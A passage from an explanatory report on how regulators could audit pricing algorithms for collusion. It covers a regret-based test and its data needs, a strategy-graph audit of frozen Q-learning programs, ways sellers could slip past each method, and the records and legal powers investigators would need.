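Auditors can also look for weak competition in a seller's own records. In 2024, Hartline and colleagues proposed a test based on regret, the extra money a seller could have earned by changing its price, given what the others charged. A colluding seller usually has higher regret than a competing one because it could earn more today by undercutting the others.

Suppose a station had a margin of 13 cents on 100 days and sold 10,000 liters a day, for a daily profit of €1,300. If it would have sold 11,500 liters at 12 cents, it would have earned €1,380, so its regret on those days is €80 a day. The auditor repeats this for every price p the seller charged, looking for the replacement q that would have earned the most:

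regret = (1/T) × Σₚ max over q of Σ [(q − c) × sales at q − (p − c) × sales at p]

T is the number of rounds, c is the seller's cost per item, and the inner sum covers only the rounds in which the seller charged p.

The auditor has to examine each price separately because sellers know things that auditors don't. Hartline and colleagues give an example in which two sellers would charge about 0.50 and 0.55 under competition. Instead, one charges 0.66. The other can recognize customers who won't pay much, so it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. No single price would have earned the second seller more, so an auditor who compared its profit only with the best single price would clear it. But in the rounds when it charged 0.66, it would have earned more at 0.60.

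The auditor needs the seller's prices, its sales and the probability with which the program chose each price, but not the source code or any data from competitors. Nobody can observe sales at a price the seller didn't charge, so the program has to try other prices at random now and then. The auditor uses the probabilities to weight the resulting sales. If the program tries a price 2% of the time, the auditor counts each sale at that price 50 times.

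The regulator sets the error rate, for example at 5%, and a threshold r for acceptable regret. With enough data, a seller whose regret is below r then has at most a 5% chance of failing, and one whose regret is above 2r has at most a 5% chance of passing. Between r and 2r, the test guarantees nothing. The number of rounds that is enough for this is

T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × highest price ÷ r)² × (1/π + 1)²

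where k is the number of possible prices, α is the error rate and π is the lowest probability with which the program tries any price. With five prices, a 5% error rate, a threshold of 10% of the highest price and each price tried at least 10% of the time, T is about 4.2 million. If the program tries some prices only 2% of the time, T rises to about 90 million.

An online store that sets a price for each visitor might collect that much data. A fuel station that sets one price an hour would need almost 480 years to reach the smaller number. The formula covers the worst case, so a real audit might need less data, but fuel stations are still poor candidates for one.

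*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) made the test more practical by letting sellers avoid some prices altogether. For an untried price, the auditor assumes the highest sales that fit the data. For instance, a station that never tried a 12-cent margin could not have sold more at 12 cents than at 11.

### How a colluding seller could pass, and an innocent one fail

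A seller can pass the regret test with high prices if the auditor doesn't know its costs, because the auditor uses whichever plausible cost makes the seller's regret smallest. Hartline and colleagues ran 100 simulations of two Q-learning programs, each lasting a million rounds. The programs mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, when the highest competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55. One seller's regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, it would pass if the auditor considered 0.3 plausible.

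*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a review of the field, also mentions this weakness. The remedy is to investigate what costs are reasonable in the market concerned. That is easier if the seller has to enter its costs into the program and the program records them.

A seller can also pass by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less. If regulators chose the easier test, which uses only the best single price, one seller could steer a competitor's learning program into charging high prices, and both sellers would still pass.

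Sellers can also fail the test without colluding. The two imaginary stores whose programs ignored each other both ended up charging $3.00 and earning $18.00 a day. Either could have earned $18.75 by charging $2.50, so both would fail. The test is still useful to drivers or shoppers, since the overcharge is real, but a court would be wrong to infer an agreement from a failure. An airline suffering from spiral-down would also fail, because it misses profits by charging too little. An auditor should therefore check whether the more profitable price is lower or higher than the actual one.

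Some proposed rules would ban programs from exchanging valuable information, even through the prices themselves. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that such a ban is incompatible with learning. They prove that for a broad class of learning programs, there are situations where the programs can't make full use of what they learn without generating valuable information about each other. If so, the presence of such information in a program's behavior is poor evidence of harm. However, the proof doesn't cover every market. The same paper cites research in which some learning programs reach the ordinary competitive outcome when competing on price, so a ban might work better in some markets than in others.

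### Auditing how programs respond

Price records show only what happened, so they may contain no punishment by a program whose rival never cut its price. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) propose testing the programs directly. An auditor freezes both companies' programs so that they stop learning, then checks what each would charge after every possible pair of prices. If each program can choose from 15 prices, there are 225 pairs. The auditor draws an arrow from each pair to the one that would follow it. In the resulting strategy graph, the arrows lead to the prices at which the programs settle.

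In a small market where two programs each choose among three prices, there are nine possible pairs of prices. In one competitive example, every pair leads straight to the low price. In the collusive examples, both programs respond to a price cut by charging the low price for a round before they return to the higher one, so every route back to the higher price passes through the pair of low prices.

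Eschenbaum and Meylahn trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs with 15 prices and measured the largest bottleneck in each graph. Its size correlated with the profit index at 0.67, so it accounts for about 45% of the variation in collusive profit. The number of price pairs leading directly to the final price was about as informative, and was lower when profits were high. The auditor can calculate both measures without knowing costs, demand, or which prices are high.

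The method has no known error rates, because the paper, a preliminary draft, sets no cutoff above which a graph counts as collusive. A bottleneck can also have an innocent cause, such as an arbitrary response to prices that the program rarely encountered. Eschenbaum and Meylahn therefore recommend the method as a first screen, to show investigators where to look. They have tested it only in simulations with two sellers.

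Programs could keep prices high without showing a bottleneck. One way is to punish a price cut forever, since the graph then has no route back to the high price. In the three-price market, 28 possible outcomes looked competitive, and 27 of them included a high price protected by permanent punishment. Programs almost never learned to punish forever on their own, but a programmer who knew about the audit could write that rule in. A program that ignores competitors' prices would also have no bottleneck, however much it charged, though the regret test might catch it. A program that keeps learning may behave differently a month after the audit.

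The auditor also needs both companies' programs. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn paired programs that had not trained together, the average profit index fell from 0.65 to 0.14. An auditor who tested one company's program against a stand-in might therefore see healthy competition.

The number of questions also grows quickly. If four sellers can each choose among 15 prices, there are 50,625 possible combinations of last prices. If the programs remember two rounds instead of one, there are more than 2.5 billion.

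### The records investigators would need

Most of these methods fail if nobody kept the right records. A useful set would include:

| Record | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| The date each store, station or building adopted the program | To compare adopters with those that hadn't adopted yet |
| Every version of the program, with its dates | To replay a decision with the right code |
| The objective and settings, and who chose them | To separate the owner's choices from the vendor's |
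| Inputs, with the time each one arrived | To replay decisions and find any private data from competitors |
| The costs entered and the probability of each price | To run the regret test |
| Recommendations, final decisions and overrides | To separate the program's influence from the manager's |

The settings and exact times are especially important because collusion depended on the settings in simulations by Carissimo and colleagues, and on timing in simulations by Conjeaud and colleagues.

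Regulators can obtain many of these records if they exist. CADE's settlement gave it Aprix's source code and the right to conduct audits, and Britain's financial regulator could demand an exchange's order messages. The CMA has its own investigatory powers and offers up to £250,000 to people who report illegal cartels, including algorithmic ones.

Private victims have a harder time because, as Harrington points out, they can't audit a vendor's program until a court lets the case proceed to discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. A study of public prices and adoption rates may be enough to get them to discovery, and California's new pleading rules should help.

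None of these powers can recover deleted records, so a rule would have to require companies to keep them before any investigation begins. Storage would cost little. A chain of 1,000 stations that each change prices 20 times a day would produce 7.3 million records a year, which at two kilobytes each would fit on a phone. Keeping old versions of a program in working order would cost more, as would paying experts to examine them. To spare small firms, the rule could apply only to vendors with a large share of a local market, such as the 20% in CADE's settlement with Aprix's maker.

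Companies will also reasonably object that the records contain trade secrets. Hartline and colleagues warn that inspecting source code could expose a developer's intellectual property and would reveal little about how a neural network behaves. The audits in this section don't require source code. For a strategy graph, a company could let the auditor question its program without handing over the code, although the auditor would have to verify that it was the program in use. The regret test uses only logs, but even a list of price probabilities could reveal much about a company's strategy.

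A regulator could keep such material confidential, but then outsiders would have to take its conclusions on trust. Adoption dates are much less sensitive than code. If regulators published them for fuel stations, whose prices are often already public, outside economists could make the comparison themselves.
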